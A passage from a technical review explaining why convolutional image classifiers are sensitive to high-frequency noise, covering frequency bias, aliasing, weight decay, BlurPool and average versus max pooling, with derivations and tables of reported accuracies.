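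Masks learned for single images kept very few frequencies, and these differed between categories. People could not recognise the filtered images, which looked like texture, but the network performed as well as before. When only those frequencies were removed, people could still recognise the images, but the network's performance fell by about 45%.

This experiment is weaker evidence for a texture bias than it looks. A sum of a few waves always makes a repeating pattern, so an image reduced to a few frequencies will resemble texture whichever frequencies are kept. The procedure also fits each mask to the network's loss on the image being masked, so it may select waves that happen to push the network towards the right label. The same masks undid adversarial perturbations, as expected if they partly encode the correct label. The experiment does show that the network's decision can depend on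 very few waves, and that these need not be high-frequency.

Abello, Hirata and Wang (2021), in *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, divided the spectrum into separate discs and tested how much each mattered. They found that middle or high frequencies are important for classification. This supports a bias toward middle or high frequencies rather than high frequencies alone, which also agrees better with the ImageNet noise tests.

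An early study suggests that a network's robustness to noise depends on its task. Heravi, Aghdam and Puig (2015), in *Analyzing Stability of Convolutional Neural Networks in the Frequency Domain*, added Gaussian noise to images that each network had classified correctly. Two traffic-sign networks still classified 94.3% and 94.2% of them correctly at a standard deviation of 20 grey levels, and 81.4% and 81.6% at 40. These results are strikingly close, given that the networks had different architectures and activation functions. A CIFAR-10 network managed only 77.7% and 42.4% at the same two noise levels. Heravi and colleagues attribute the stability on traffic signs to simpler objects, but the traffic-sign images were also somewhat larger, at 48 × 48 pixels instead of 32 × 32, which may account for some of the difference.

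### A linear example

A linear classifier with two frequencies is enough to show why a classifier would give much weight to such a faint part of the image. The example uses invented numbers and does not model a ResNet.

The classifier separates two equally common classes. It multiplies the image's component at each frequency by a weight w and adds the results to get a score. Let Δμ be the difference between the class averages at a given frequency, and let S be the image power there, meaning the variance within each class. The average scores of the two classes differ by Σ wΔμ, and if the components vary independently, the variance of the score within each class is Σ w²S.

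The best classifier makes the gap as large as possible relative to the spread. Raising one weight slightly widens the gap in proportion to Δμ and adds variance in proportion to wS. At the optimum the ratio of these two must be the same at every frequency, or else moving weight from one frequency to another would help. Therefore

w ∝ Δμ / S.

In photographs, S is about a hundred times smaller at ten times the frequency. For example, S might be 1 at a low frequency and 0.01 at a high one, while Δμ is 2 at the low frequency and 0.1 at the high one. The weight Δμ/S is then 2 at the low frequency and 10 at the high one, even though the classes differ twenty times less at the high frequency.

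Now add noise of variance σ² = 0.1 at both frequencies. Through the low frequency it adds 2² × 0.1 = 0.4 to the variance of the score, and through the high frequency 10² × 0.1 = 10. If the noise is present during training, the classifier meets a total variance of S + σ² at each frequency, and the best weight becomes

w ∝ Δμ / (S + σ²).

This barely changes the weight where the image is strong, but divides it by eleven where the image is weak. The table gives the resulting accuracies in percent, assuming all components are normally distributed.

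| Classifier | Low weight | High weight | Clean images | Noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean images | 2.0 | 10.0 | 86.8 | 73.8 |
| Low frequency only | 2.0 | 0 | 84.1 | 83.0 |
| Trained with noise | 1.8 | 0.9 | 84.7 | 83.3 |

High frequencies add under three points of accuracy on clean images and subtract about nine under noise. Training with noise reverses most of this effect, but it slightly lowers clean accuracy and leaves accuracy dependent mostly on low frequencies. This fits what Yin and colleagues observed after training with Gaussian noise, including the drop in accuracy on foggy images.

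In real photographs, unlike in the example, Δμ is close to zero at any single fine frequency. Shifting a photograph by one pixel reverses the sign of a wave at π, so each class's average nearly cancels over many photographs. A real network therefore has to detect how much fine texture is present, wherever it is in the image. The example's reasoning probably still applies to the filter that detects this texture, which must amplify faint detail strongly for it to affect the classification.

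A more serious objection is that the example doesn't involve convolution. If the data alone explained the dependence on high frequencies, a network without convolutions would learn to use fine detail just as readily.

### Small filters with shared weights

Ortega Caro and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and found that it is not true. Their explanation relies on implicit bias. A large network can fit its training images in many ways, and its architecture, starting weights and training algorithm influence which solution training finds, even though no term in the loss favors that solution.

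They compared four designs. A fully connected network gives every unit its own weight for every pixel. An ordinary convolutional network has small kernels and uses the same weights at every position. The other two designs each change one property of the convolutional network. One has kernels as wide as the image, and the other keeps the small kernels but has separate weights at each position.

In the most direct experiment, researchers added a faint random pattern to every training and test image. The pattern was the same for all images in a category and lay in a narrow ring of frequencies, with its strength adjusted to the image power in that ring. A network that detected the pattern could classify almost perfectly. Otherwise, its accuracy would stay near the usual level, about 40% for these simple networks. The table gives accuracies in percent for linear networks with three hidden layers.

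| Design | Low ring | Middle ring | High ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small kernels, shared weights | 100.0 | 94.2 | 98.5 |
| Small kernels, separate weights | 100.0 | 47.4 | 54.7 |
| Image-wide kernels, shared weights | 100.0 | 39.8 | 41.0 |
| Fully connected | 100.0 | 46.4 | 41.2 |

Every design used the low-frequency signal, but only the ordinary convolutional one made much use of the middle- and high-frequency signals. A fully connected linear network can represent any linear function of the pixels, including the one the convolutional network found, so the gap must come from training rather than from what the networks can compute. Depth also mattered, since the convolutional network with one hidden layer reached only 50.0% in the middle ring and 53.6% in the high one.

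Ortega Caro and colleagues explain the role of kernel size with the Fourier uncertainty principle: a kernel confined to a few pixels cannot also be confined to a narrow range of frequencies. A one-pixel kernel, for example, responds equally to all frequencies. They tested kernels from 3 × 3 to 32 × 32 on greyscale CIFAR-10 and found that smaller kernels had a larger share of their energy outside the low frequencies, and that adding layers widened the difference.

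The principle requires only that a small kernel have a broad frequency response, and such a kernel can still be a low-pass filter, as a 3 × 3 average is. But high frequencies occupy most of the frequency plane, so a broad response will usually have most of its energy there unless training suppresses it. The middle ring gave nearly the same result as the high one, so this bias is better described as "less confined to low frequencies" than as "drawn to the highest".

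Whether the bias has any effect still depends on the data. The four designs differed in the same way on CIFAR-100, but Ortega Caro and colleagues found no difference between them on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with little useful fine detail. Dependence on high frequencies seems to require both fine detail that predicts the label and an architecture that readily learns it.

The evidence about random noise is indirect because, apart from the hidden-signal test, Ortega Caro and colleagues mostly examined the spectra of adversarial perturbations. In their theory for linear networks, the perturbation should be proportional to the learned weights, but across their networks the rank correlation between the spectra of the perturbations and the weights was only 0.24 to 0.50. Changing the architecture changed which frequencies were vulnerable, but the attacks still succeeded on at least 99.7%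 of images for every architecture.

### Convolutions amplify, self-attention averages

Ortega Caro and colleagues tested larger networks by comparing vision transformers (ViTs) with a ResNet-18. They trained the ViTs to about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and stopped training the ResNet-18 at a similar accuracy. Attacks on the ViTs had more of their energy at low frequencies than attacks on the ResNet-18. A ViT still contains something like a convolution, because its first layer applies the same weights to every image patch. When they gave each patch its own weights, the attack spectra shifted to even lower frequencies.

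Park and Kim, in their paper on vision transformers, call convolutions high-pass filters and self-attention a low-pass filter. The second half of this has a simple basis, since the positive weights in self-attention add up to 1. If the weights h(k) were the same at every position, the frequency response would satisfy

|H(ω)| = |Σ h(k) e^(−iωk)| ≤ Σ h(k) = 1 = H(0),

so no frequency could pass more strongly than zero. A convolution may have negative weights, and then this limit disappears. The kernel (−1, 2, −1) removes a constant completely and multiplies a wave at π by four.

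Kanai and colleagues, building on work by Tsuzuku and Sato, write a convolution as a matrix whose singular vectors are Fourier waves. Each wave passes through with its own gain, so the most damaging noise of a given size is a single wave at the frequency with the highest gain. In a stack of convolutions the gains multiply, so ten layers that each amplify one frequency by 1.2 amplify it about sixfold in total. This explains why single waves make such an effective attack, but not which frequency has the highest gain.

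Park and Kim's measurements of feature maps seem to favour high frequencies, but they don't settle that question, for two reasons. First, the amplitudes are relative to the one at frequency zero, so a layer that only lowers the mean of a map also counts as amplifying fine detail. Second, amplification alone does not make noise overwhelm the image, since a linear filter multiplies the image and the noise at each frequency by the same factor. Amplification does harm only when later layers add the noisy frequencies to cleaner ones without scaling the noisy ones back down, as the linear classifier above does.

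The ViT results also cast doubt on convolution as the cause. Besides self-attention, a ViT has MLP layers, small fully connected networks that process each position separately. Park and Kim found that these layers also amplify high frequencies. MLP layers have no spatial kernel, so the amplification must come from their activation function, or from combining channels in a way that cancels the coarse pattern the channels share. A ResNet also applies activation functions and combines channels in this way. A more cautious reading is that self-attention averages over positions and most other layers don't.

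### Do 3 × 3 kernels explain the weakness near 0.3π?

Park and Kim's explanation for this weakness, averaging by 3 × 3 convolutions, does not hold for the ResNet-50 normally used on ImageNet. If convolutions acted as plain averages, the 7 × 7 filters in the first layer would remove a wave with a period of seven pixels (a frequency of 2π/7, or about 0.29π), because such a wave averages to zero over seven neighbouring pixels. The network should then be robust very close to the frequency where it is actually weakest.

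The 3 × 3 filters come later, after the stem has halved the resolution twice. A wave at 0.3π that survived the first halving would be at 0.6π, and the second halving would fold it to 0.8π. Its period would then be 2.5 positions, short enough for a 3 × 3 average to weaken it greatly. (This ignores the ReLU and the max pooling in between, which would add other frequencies.)

A better guess assumes that the filters detect patterns instead of averaging them. A filter that responds to a light stripe beside a dark one responds most strongly when about one cycle fits inside it, which for a width of seven pixels again means 0.29π. The same reasoning would place the peak at 0.67π for a 3 × 3 first layer, which ResNets for CIFAR-10 often have. It also fits the finding by Ortega Caro and colleagues that ViTs with smaller patches, whose first layer has smaller filters, had higher-frequency perturbations.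 This is still only a guess, but it could be tested by retraining ResNet-50 with first-layer filters of several sizes and checking whether the weak band moves.

### Aliasing as a cause

The causes described so far make a network use fine detail. Aliasing could harm even a network that uses only coarse shapes, because it turns fine noise into coarse noise before the noise reaches the later layers. If a feature map contains white noise, halving its resolution without filtering leaves each remaining frequency with four times the noise power it would have after an ideal low-pass filter.

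Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022), in *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, show how an attacker could exploit aliasing. Their toy system computes the horizontal gradient of an image and keeps only every second row and column. The attacker alters the pixels that the system keeps and uses the discarded ones to make the change less visible. Changing pixels by at most 16 grey levels is enough to change the output drastically, although the picture looks the same to a person.

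Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba identify max pooling and the ReLU as sources of aliasing besides downsampling, and approximate the ReLU by a polynomial that includes a squared term. Karantzas and colleagues calculate that squaring the sum of two waves at frequencies a and b produces new waves at 2a, 2b, a + b and a − b. For fine waves at 0.9π and 0.8π, these are 1.8π, 1.6π, 1.7π and 0.1π. A pixel grid can't represent the first three, which appear as 0.2π, 0.4π and 0.3π. So all four new waves are coarse before any downsampling, and the one at 0.1π arises without aliasing. Even a network without strided layers would therefore move some fine noise to low frequencies.

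It is harder to say how much of a real network's vulnerability comes from these routes. Grabinski and colleagues (2022) developed a measure of aliasing in downsampling layers and, according to *Fix your downsampling ASAP!* (2023), found less of it in adversarially robust models than in others. The title of their paper, *Aliasing Coincides with CNNs Vulnerability towards Adversarial Attacks*, describes only a correlation. Less aliasing could easily be a result of robustness rather than a cause. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that adversarial training moves a network's sensitivity towards low frequencies, and feature maps with weaker high frequencies produce less aliasing when downsampled.

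Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba went further by changing the network and observing the result. They blurred the feature maps of a VGG11 and a ResNet-50 before subsampling. They also temporarily doubled the resolution of the maps around each ReLU and max pooling step, and blurred them there too. Finally, they shifted the input of each ReLU so that at least 60% of the values in a channel stayed above zero. The modified networks resisted weak gradient attacks better on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a set of 64 × 64 pixel photographs, without any adversarial training.

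That shows that the modifications cause some robustness, but not that they do so by reducing aliasing. A blur also averages out noise and weakens high frequencies that would not have folded. The shifted ReLU cuts off fewer values, which makes the network more nearly linear and could change its response to attacks for reasons unrelated to sampling. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba report that blurring was not enough and that the shifted ReLU was essential. They argue that an attack with very strong high frequencies leaves a relatively large aliasing error even after a blur, but the result fits at least as well with the explanation that the network became more nearly linear. They also measured robustness to computed attacks, not to random noise, so the case that aliasing matters for ordinary grain relies more on the arithmetic of folding than on experiment.

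### Weight decay and the limits of looking at weights

If large weights at high frequencies make a network fragile, shrinking them should help. Weight decay, or L2 regularisation, adds a penalty to the training loss that is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. For a linear model trained on squared error, this has exactly the same effect as training with noise. Averaged over noise n of variance σ² in each pixel,

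E[(w · (x + n) − y)²] = E[(w · x − y)²] + σ²‖w‖²,

where y is the target and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The linear example would therefore predict that weight decay suppresses the high frequencies and makes the classifier more robust to noise.

Lu (2025), in *Frequency Regularization*, found what looks like the first effect without the second. Lu trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with weight decay, with dropout (which randomly switches off units during training) or with neither, and took the Fourier transform of the 3 × 3 kernels in the first layer. The kernels' high-frequency energy grew to 5.5 times its initial value with neither method, 2.6 times with dropout and 2.4 times with weight decay.

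The network with weight decay was the most accurate on clean images, at 94.5% compared with 92.0% for the unregularised one, and it scored over six points higher on reduced-resolution images. But its accuracy fell faster as Lu added Gaussian noise. He suggests that it had specialised in smooth, clean signals and lacked the unregularised network's redundant features.

The network's robustness to low resolution suggests that it relied less on fine detail, but the measurement of its weights is much less convincing. Weight decay shrinks all weights, and Lu's measure doesn't divide by the kernels' total energy, so their high-frequency energy could fall even if its share of the total stayed the same. The measure also covers only one layer. His preliminary test, in which a small fully connected network had to fit a sum of three sine waves, doesn't show a clean low-pass effect either. Moderate weight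 decay reduced the fit to the middle-frequency wave by more (43%) than the fit to the highest-frequency wave (34%).

Smaller weights do not necessarily make a ResNet less sensitive. ResNets normally apply batch normalisation after a convolution, which rescales each channel to a standard spread. If weight decay halves a filter's weights, the normalisation roughly doubles the output to compensate. The equivalence between weight decay and training noise holds for a linear model without normalisation, but not for these ResNets.

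Kanai and colleagues found another weakness of weight decay. They trained networks on five small-image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and attacked them with single waves. Penalising the squares or absolute values of the weights gave much protection only when the penalty was strong enough to keep the network from fitting its training data. They got better robustness, including against high-frequency noise, by penalising only the absolute value of the *sum* of each kernel's weights, which lets individual weights be large.

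Limiting the sum of a kernel's weights may protect against high-frequency noise because of the ReLU, even though that sum is the kernel's response at frequency zero. Kanai and colleagues point out that the values entering most convolutions have just passed through a ReLU and cannot be negative. A high-frequency wave that has lost its negative half has a positive mean, and the next kernel multiplies that mean by the sum of its weights. If this explains the protection, part of the harm from high-frequency noise reaches the later layers at frequency zero, and inspecting only the kernels' high frequencies would miss it.

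## What does a blur before downsampling do to noise?

Blurring a feature map before halving its resolution removes high-frequency noise that would otherwise become low-frequency noise, and it also weakens some of the low-frequency noise already there. Zhang designed BlurPool, the best-known layer of this kind, to keep a network's output the same when a photograph moves by a pixel. Better resistance to noise turned out to be a by-product.

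### How BlurPool works

In max pooling, the blur goes between taking the maximum at every position and subsampling, so that

Subsample ∘ Max becomes Subsample ∘ Blur ∘ Max,

where the operation on the right acts first. In Zhang's example row, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, wrapped round at the ends, the larger of each value and its right-hand neighbour gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. Blurring this with (1, 2, 1)/4 gives 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, and then the same again. Depending on whether the input has shifted by one place, subsampling now leaves either 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 or 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75. These are much closer to each other than the two results of ordinary max pooling, and both have the same mean as the full row.

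For a strided convolution, the network computes the convolution at every position, applies the ReLU, blurs the result and then subsamples it. The blur comes after the ReLU so that it also weakens the high frequencies that the ReLU creates. Average pooling is already a blur with the kernel (1, 1)/2, so Zhang replaces it with a stronger blur.

The blur kernel is fixed, so it adds no trainable parameters. In practice the blur and the subsampling are one operation, computed only at the positions the network keeps. On a 13-layer VGG network for CIFAR-10, taking the maximum at every position added 3.0% to the running time, and the (1, 2, 1) blur added another 5.5%. Blurring a strided convolution adds more computation, because removing the stride means computing four times as many values. Zhang therefore leaves the first strided convolution of ResNet-50, which works on the full-size image, unchanged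 and applies the blur at the max pooling and the three later halvings of resolution.

On CIFAR-10, Zhang also tried blurring before the maximum instead of after it. This lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 92.6% with a seven-weight kernel, and made the network slightly less consistent when the image shifted. Letting training adjust the kernel left accuracy about the same but also reduced consistency. With the five-weight kernel, two shifted copies of an image got the same label 97.3% of the time, compared with 98.4% for the fixed blur. Ordinary training does not optimize for consistency, so it may not preserve the blur.

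### How much noise each kernel leaves

Suppose every value in a map carries independent noise of variance σ². The variances of independent terms add up, so a weighted sum with weights h(k) has noise variance

σ² · Σ h(k)².

Applying the kernel along both axes squares the factor Σ h(k)². For the kernel (1, 2, 1)/4, the factor is (1 + 4 + 1)/16 = 0.375 along one axis and about 0.14 in two dimensions. Subsampling alone doesn't change the noise variance of the values it keeps.

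The same factor equals the average of the squared frequency response over the whole frequency plane, so we can separate the noise that was already at low frequencies, below π/2 along both axes, from the noise that folds into that range when downsampling halves the resolution. The table gives both parts as multiples of σ², and the share of a wave's amplitude that each kernel keeps when the wave runs along one axis.

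| Kernel | Total noise | Already low | Folded | Wave at 0.3π | Wave at 0.7π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (1, 1)/2 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| (1, 2, 1)/4 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| (1, 4, 6, 4, 1)/16 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.002 | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| Ideal low-pass filter | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

The two longer kernels leave less noise than an ideal filter would, but only because they weaken low frequencies that the smaller map could have represented. At those frequencies, the image loses the same share of its amplitude as the noise.

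The drop in total noise therefore overstates the benefit. Without a blur, folding leaves each surviving frequency with four times its original noise power. A blur scales the image and the noise at a surviving frequency by the same factor, so it can improve their ratio only by keeping the folded noise out. The ratio can improve at most fourfold in power, even though the five-weight kernel cuts the total noise about thirteenfold. The rest of the cut comes from weakening fine and medium detail relative to coarse detail, which later layers could reverse with larger weights.

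The three-weight kernel removes almost all the folded noise, so the five-weight kernel has little left to remove. This may be why the five-weight kernel did no better under Gaussian noise when Zhang tested both in a ResNet-50, even though in theory it leaves only half as much noise.

### Following a wave through several halvings

A (1, 2, 1) blur weakens a wave at 0.3π, in the band where Park and Kim found ResNet-50 most vulnerable, much more after two unfiltered halvings than before them. Before the halvings, the blur keeps 79% of the wave. The halvings move the wave to 0.8π, where the same blur keeps only 10%.

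A blur deeper in the network covers a wider area of the input image. After two halvings, neighbouring values lie four pixels apart on the original image, so a kernel with three weights spans nine pixels. If the layers in between only subsample, the (1, 2, 1) kernel's response to an input wave at frequency ω is cos²(ω) when applied before the second halving and cos²(2ω) when applied before the third. BlurPool blurs at both places in a ResNet-50. The table compares using both blurs with using only the one before the third halving.

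| Wave in the image | Frequency before second halving | Frequency before third halving | Kept by the later blur alone | Kept by both blurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1π | 0.2π | 0.4π | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| 0.3π | 0.6π | 0.8π | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.45π | 0.9π | 0.2π | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| 0.5π | π | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.7π | 0.6π | 0.8π | 0.10 | 0.03 |

A later blur can remove a wave only if downsampling has left the wave at a frequency the blur filters out. A wave at 0.5π has become a constant by the third halving, and no low-pass filter can remove a constant. A blur before the second halving would have removed the wave completely. The drawback is that the two blurs also remove about 40% of a wave at 0.1π, which repeats every 20 pixels and may well belong to the outline of an object.

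The waves at 0.3π and 0.7π end up the same because the first halving, which has no blur, turns both into 0.6π. In a ResNet-50 this match is exact, apart from effects at the image's edge, because the first convolution comes before any ReLU. Later layers receive the same wave in both cases, differing only in strength and phase. For waves along one axis, any difference in the harm done at 0.3π and 0.7π must therefore come from the 7 × 7 filters in the first layer. This agrees with the guess that those filters set the weak band. It also means that, with BlurPool, how well the first layer suppresses fine grain depends entirely on training.

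### What this arithmetic leaves out

The ReLU makes the noise depend on the image. It removes the noise where the clean value is well below zero and passes it unchanged where the clean value is well above zero. Where the clean value is exactly zero, Gaussian noise has a variance of 0.34σ² and a positive mean of 0.40σ after the ReLU. The blur reduces the variance but not the mean, because a low-pass filter does not change a constant.

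Noise in neighbouring values of a feature map is also rarely independent. If two neighbours have a correlation of ρ, averaging them leaves a variance of σ²(1 + ρ)/2. A 2 × 2 average of noise with ρ = 0.5 along each axis therefore leaves 0.56σ² instead of 0.25σ². Smooth filters produce positive correlations, and so does taking a maximum at every position, since neighbouring windows share most of their values. Filters that subtract neighbours produce negative correlations. For example, a kernel of (−1, 1) gives white noise a correlation of −0.5, so averaging two of its outputs removes more noise than the table suggests, but it also removes much of the fine edge that the filter had detected.

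Training with BlurPool also changes the weights a network learns. On CIFAR-10, Zhang found that the learned filters became smoother throughout the network, and smoothest with the widest blur kernels, rather than sharper to compensate for the blur. Some of BlurPool's effect on noise may therefore come from the surrounding convolutions, which the arithmetic assumes are fixed.

### Average pooling and max pooling in theory

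*Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (September 2025, presented at ICML 2026) examines the effect of replacing max pooling with average pooling in a ResNet's stem.

For a window of k values with independent Gaussian noise of variance σ², the average is unbiased and has a variance of σ²/k. The maximum tends to be a value that the noise has raised, so its error is positive on average. This bias is largest when the clean values are equal. According to the paper, it is then 1.03σ for a 2 × 2 window and 1.49σ for a 3 × 3 window. The mean squared errors are 1.55σ² and 2.56σ², compared with 0.25σ² and 0.11σ² for averaging. If one clean value is far above the rest, the maximum is that value plus its noise, and the mean squared error is σ².

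Average pooling also does better in the worst case. It shrinks the norm of any perturbation by at least a factor of √k, while max pooling can leave the norm unchanged.

BlurPool still takes the maximum, so it keeps the maximum's bias. In a flat region this bias is the same everywhere, and a blur does not change a constant. The blur does reduce the variance, but the variance (the mean squared error minus the squared bias) is only 0.49σ² for a 2 × 2 maximum and 0.36σ² for a 3 × 3 one even before the blur.

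These calculations compare each operation with its own output on a clean image, which favors averaging because they ignore how much it shrinks the signal. Suppose one value in a 2 × 2 window is A and the other three are zero. The average is A/4 with noise of standard deviation σ/2, so the signal-to-noise ratio is A/(2σ). If A is much larger than σ, the maximum is close to A with noise of σ, which doubles the ratio to A/σ. If all four values are A, averaging achieves a ratio of 2A/σ. Averaging therefore works well for broad, even responses, but a strong isolated response stands out more from the noise after max pooling.

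The paper also finds that shot noise, whose variance grows with brightness, averages out at the same rate within an evenly lit patch. Salt-and-pepper noise replaces a share q of pixels with black or white. It does not average out completely, because it shifts the mean of a patch of brightness x by q(1/2 − x) however large the window is. The paper therefore suggests taking the median instead of the mean.

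### Networks trained with each kind of pooling

To test the effect on whole networks, the researchers trained ResNets from scratch on five sets of photographs. They added white noise to the test images only, with a standard deviation between 26 and 56 grey levels, and averaged the results of five training runs. In a ResNet-50, using average pooling instead of max pooling in the stem raised accuracy on noisy aircraft photographs from 27.3% to 43.1%, but on noisy bird photographs only from 26.1% to 26.8%.

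The table gives clean and noisy test accuracies, in percent, for ResNet-50-D, a ResNet-50 variant with three 3 × 3 layers in its stem instead of one 7 × 7 layer. "Fixed position" means plain subsampling, which keeps the value at the same position in each window.

| Photographs | Max pooling | Fixed position | Average pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs (37 breeds) | 85.3 → 47.8 | 84.7 → 45.2 | 84.8 → 53.6 |
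| Objects (Caltech-101) | 80.5 → 59.8 | 80.7 → 58.3 | 81.6 → 61.6 |
| Aircraft | 68.8 → 31.5 | 68.3 → 26.9 | 69.6 → 44.8 |
| Birds (200 species) | 67.3 → 26.0 | 66.4 → 27.4 | 65.9 → 31.1 |
| Cars | 84.8 → 54.8 | 83.6 → 51.6 | 83.2 → 55.3 |

Average pooling was the most accurate under noise on all five sets and lost little accuracy on clean images. Its largest losses on clean images were 1.6 points on cars and 1.4 on birds, and its accuracy rose slightly on aircraft and Caltech-101. The benefit under noise varied widely between sets. Accuracy rose by 13 points on aircraft, more than twice as much as on any other set, but by only half a point on cars, which is less than the variation between training runs. The pattern was the same for the deeper ResNet-101-D, which gained 10.4 points on aircraft and 0.4 on cars.

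The paper doesn't explain why aircraft benefit so much. It may be because many of them appear against plain sky, where neighbouring values are nearly equal and the maximum has its largest bias. Nobody seems to have tested this, for instance by replacing the backgrounds.

The results for networks that keep the value at a fixed position show that mean squared error is a poor guide to accuracy. In a flat region, keeping that value gives an error of σ², which is lower than the error from taking the maximum. Yet these networks did worse under noise than those with max pooling on every dataset except birds, at both depths. This is probably because a constant bias does less harm than scatter, and taking the maximum removes some of the scatter while keeping one value removes none. If so, BlurPool's failure to remove the bias matters less than the theory implies.

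The researchers also trained networks with average pooling at every halving, based on Zhang's design. ResNet-50-D's mean accuracy under noise over the five sets was 44.0% with max pooling, 49.3% with average pooling in the stem alone, and 50.7% with average pooling throughout. For ResNet-101-D, extending average pooling beyond the stem made almost no difference. The researchers conclude that most of the gain comes from the pooling in the stem. ResNet-D had less to gain from the change because it already uses some average pooling in its later halvings, but the result was similar for the original ResNet-50. With average pooling throughout, it scored 42.3% on noisy aircraft and 27.5% on noisy birds, about the same as with average pooling in the stem alone.

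Blurring may matter most in the stem because the noise there has passed through few nonlinear layers and still resembles the high-frequency noise in the input. By later layers, ReLUs and earlier downsampling have changed it.

### Larger kernels and smaller images

The paper also proves two theorems about how fast noise falls as a blur widens. A k × k low-pass kernel leaves noise of at most a constant times σ²/k². A plain average shows why, since its k² weights are each 1/k² and their squares add up to 1/k². By the same reasoning, if an image is blurred and then shrunk by a factor of s, and the blur's width grows in proportion to s, the remaining noise is proportional to σ²/s².

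Both theorems assume a low-pass kernel. BlurPool's kernels are low-pass by design, but the filters a network learns in its first layer may not be. The theorems also cover only the noise power, not its strength relative to the image. Halving every weight of a filter would quarter the noise power without making the image any clearer.

Larger first-layer kernels improved robustness in the controlled tests, but kernel size does not explain every comparison. With average pooling throughout, the original ResNet-50, which has a 7 × 7 first layer, was less accurate under noise than ResNet-50-D on all five sets, by 0.7 to 8.6 points. ResNet-50-D starts with three 3 × 3 layers, the first with a stride, so each output of this stem draws on an 11 × 11 area. The area a stem covers may therefore matter more than the size of any one kernel, although the two networks also differ in how their skip connections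 downsample.

The theorem on downsampling applies only if the noise is present before the image is shrunk. Downsampling does not average noise that is added afterward, so any advantage low-resolution networks have against such noise would need another explanation.

### The survey of 1,174 models

These experiments follow from a survey of 1,174 pretrained models, which the researchers tested on ImageNet with noise of 51 to 112 grey levels. They ranked the models by accuracy on clean images and again on noisy ones, and used the change in rank to measure robustness. Models with larger first-layer kernels, smaller input images and average pooling tended to move up the ranking.

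Four vision transformers from the survey show that a change in rank can mislead. ViT-B/32 cuts the image into patches of 32 × 32 pixels and ViT-B/16 into patches of 16 × 16, so ViT-B/32 has the larger first-layer kernel.

| Model and training data | Clean | Noisy | Places gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet | 74.9 | 58.4 | 506 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 79.2 | 62.2 | 375 |
| ViT-B/32, larger dataset first | 80.7 | 65.3 | 327 |
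| ViT-B/16, larger dataset first | 84.5 | 71.2 | 65 |

ViT-B/32 trained on ImageNet rose 506 places, the paper's largest reported gain, but it remained less accurate under noise than ViT-B/16. The two lost about the same amount of accuracy, 16.5 and 16.9 points. The rank gains are even more misleading for the models trained on a larger dataset. There, ViT-B/16 gained far fewer places than ViT-B/32, even though it was more accurate on both clean and noisy images and lost fewer points to the noise. It began in 257th place, so it had less room to rise.

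The paper defends the measure with a model in which accuracy falls linearly as noise gets stronger. One network then overtakes another once the noise is strong enough for the difference in their slopes to cancel the other's lead. The number of places a network gains therefore depends on how many networks were just ahead of it at the start, as well as on its own slope. Two equally robust networks can get very different scores if one starts in a crowded part of the ranking. The paper advises comparing pairs of architectures instead of reading scores alone, but the pairs in the table are such comparisons. It recommends the ViT-B/32 with the larger dataset as an example of a robust design, although the matching ViT-B/16 scored six points higher under noise.

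The evidence on image size is stronger because the effect also appears in the accuracies. ViT-B/16 trained with the larger dataset scored 86.0% on clean images at 384 × 384 pixels and 84.5% at 224 × 224, but under noise the 224 × 224 version was slightly ahead, with 71.2% against 70.9%. The order also reversed in two of the three other such pairs. In the third, ViT-B/32 trained on ImageNet alone, the larger image size remained better under noise.

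The survey also found, in a result unrelated to filtering, that transformers from CLIP, a method that trains a network to match images with captions, were less robust than those trained on labels. The paper attributes this to preprocessing. CLIP divides pixel values by about 0.27 and the label-trained models divide them by 0.5, so the same noise is almost twice as large when it reaches the CLIP network. Fine-tuning one CLIP model on the cat and dog photographs with the larger divisor raised its accuracy under noise from 54.0% to 75.6%. The larger divisor shrinks the image and the noise by the same factor, so the gain presumably depends on how the pretrained weights respond to smaller input values. The gain of 21.6 points matches the largest accuracy gain in the paper's abstract and exceeds the 15.8 points that average pooling added for ResNet-50 on aircraft.

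## How much does blurring help on corrupted images, and what does it cost on clean ones?

Blurring with a short kernel, and only before downsampling, usually makes a network slightly more accurate on clean photographs. The gain on corrupted photographs is less certain. Zhang measured a clear drop in errors under noise, but a later group that retrained its own unblurred network for comparison found almost no drop.

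### Nine networks with BlurPool

Zhang added BlurPool to nine ImageNet networks and tested three kernels in each. The table gives accuracy on clean images, in percent. The last column shows how often a network gives two shifted copies of an image the same label, first without a blur and then with the five-weight kernel.

| Network | No blur | (1, 1) | (1, 2, 1) | (1, 4, 6, 4, 1) | Same label after a shift |
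|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.6 | 57.2 | 56.9 | 56.6 | 78.2 → 82.5 |
| VGG16 | 71.6 | 72.2 | 72.2 | 72.3 | 88.5 → 90.2 |
| VGG16 with batch normalisation | 73.4 | 74.0 | 73.9 | 74.1 | 89.2 → 91.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.7 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 71.4 | 85.1 → 88.3 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3 | 74.5 | 74.3 | 74.2 | 87.6 → 89.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.2 | 76.8 | 76.8 | 77.0 | 89.2 → 91.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.4 | 77.8 | 78.1 | 77.9 | 89.8 → 91.7 |
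| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 75.0 | 75.1 | 75.0 | 88.8 → 90.4 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.5 | 86.5 → 87.8 |

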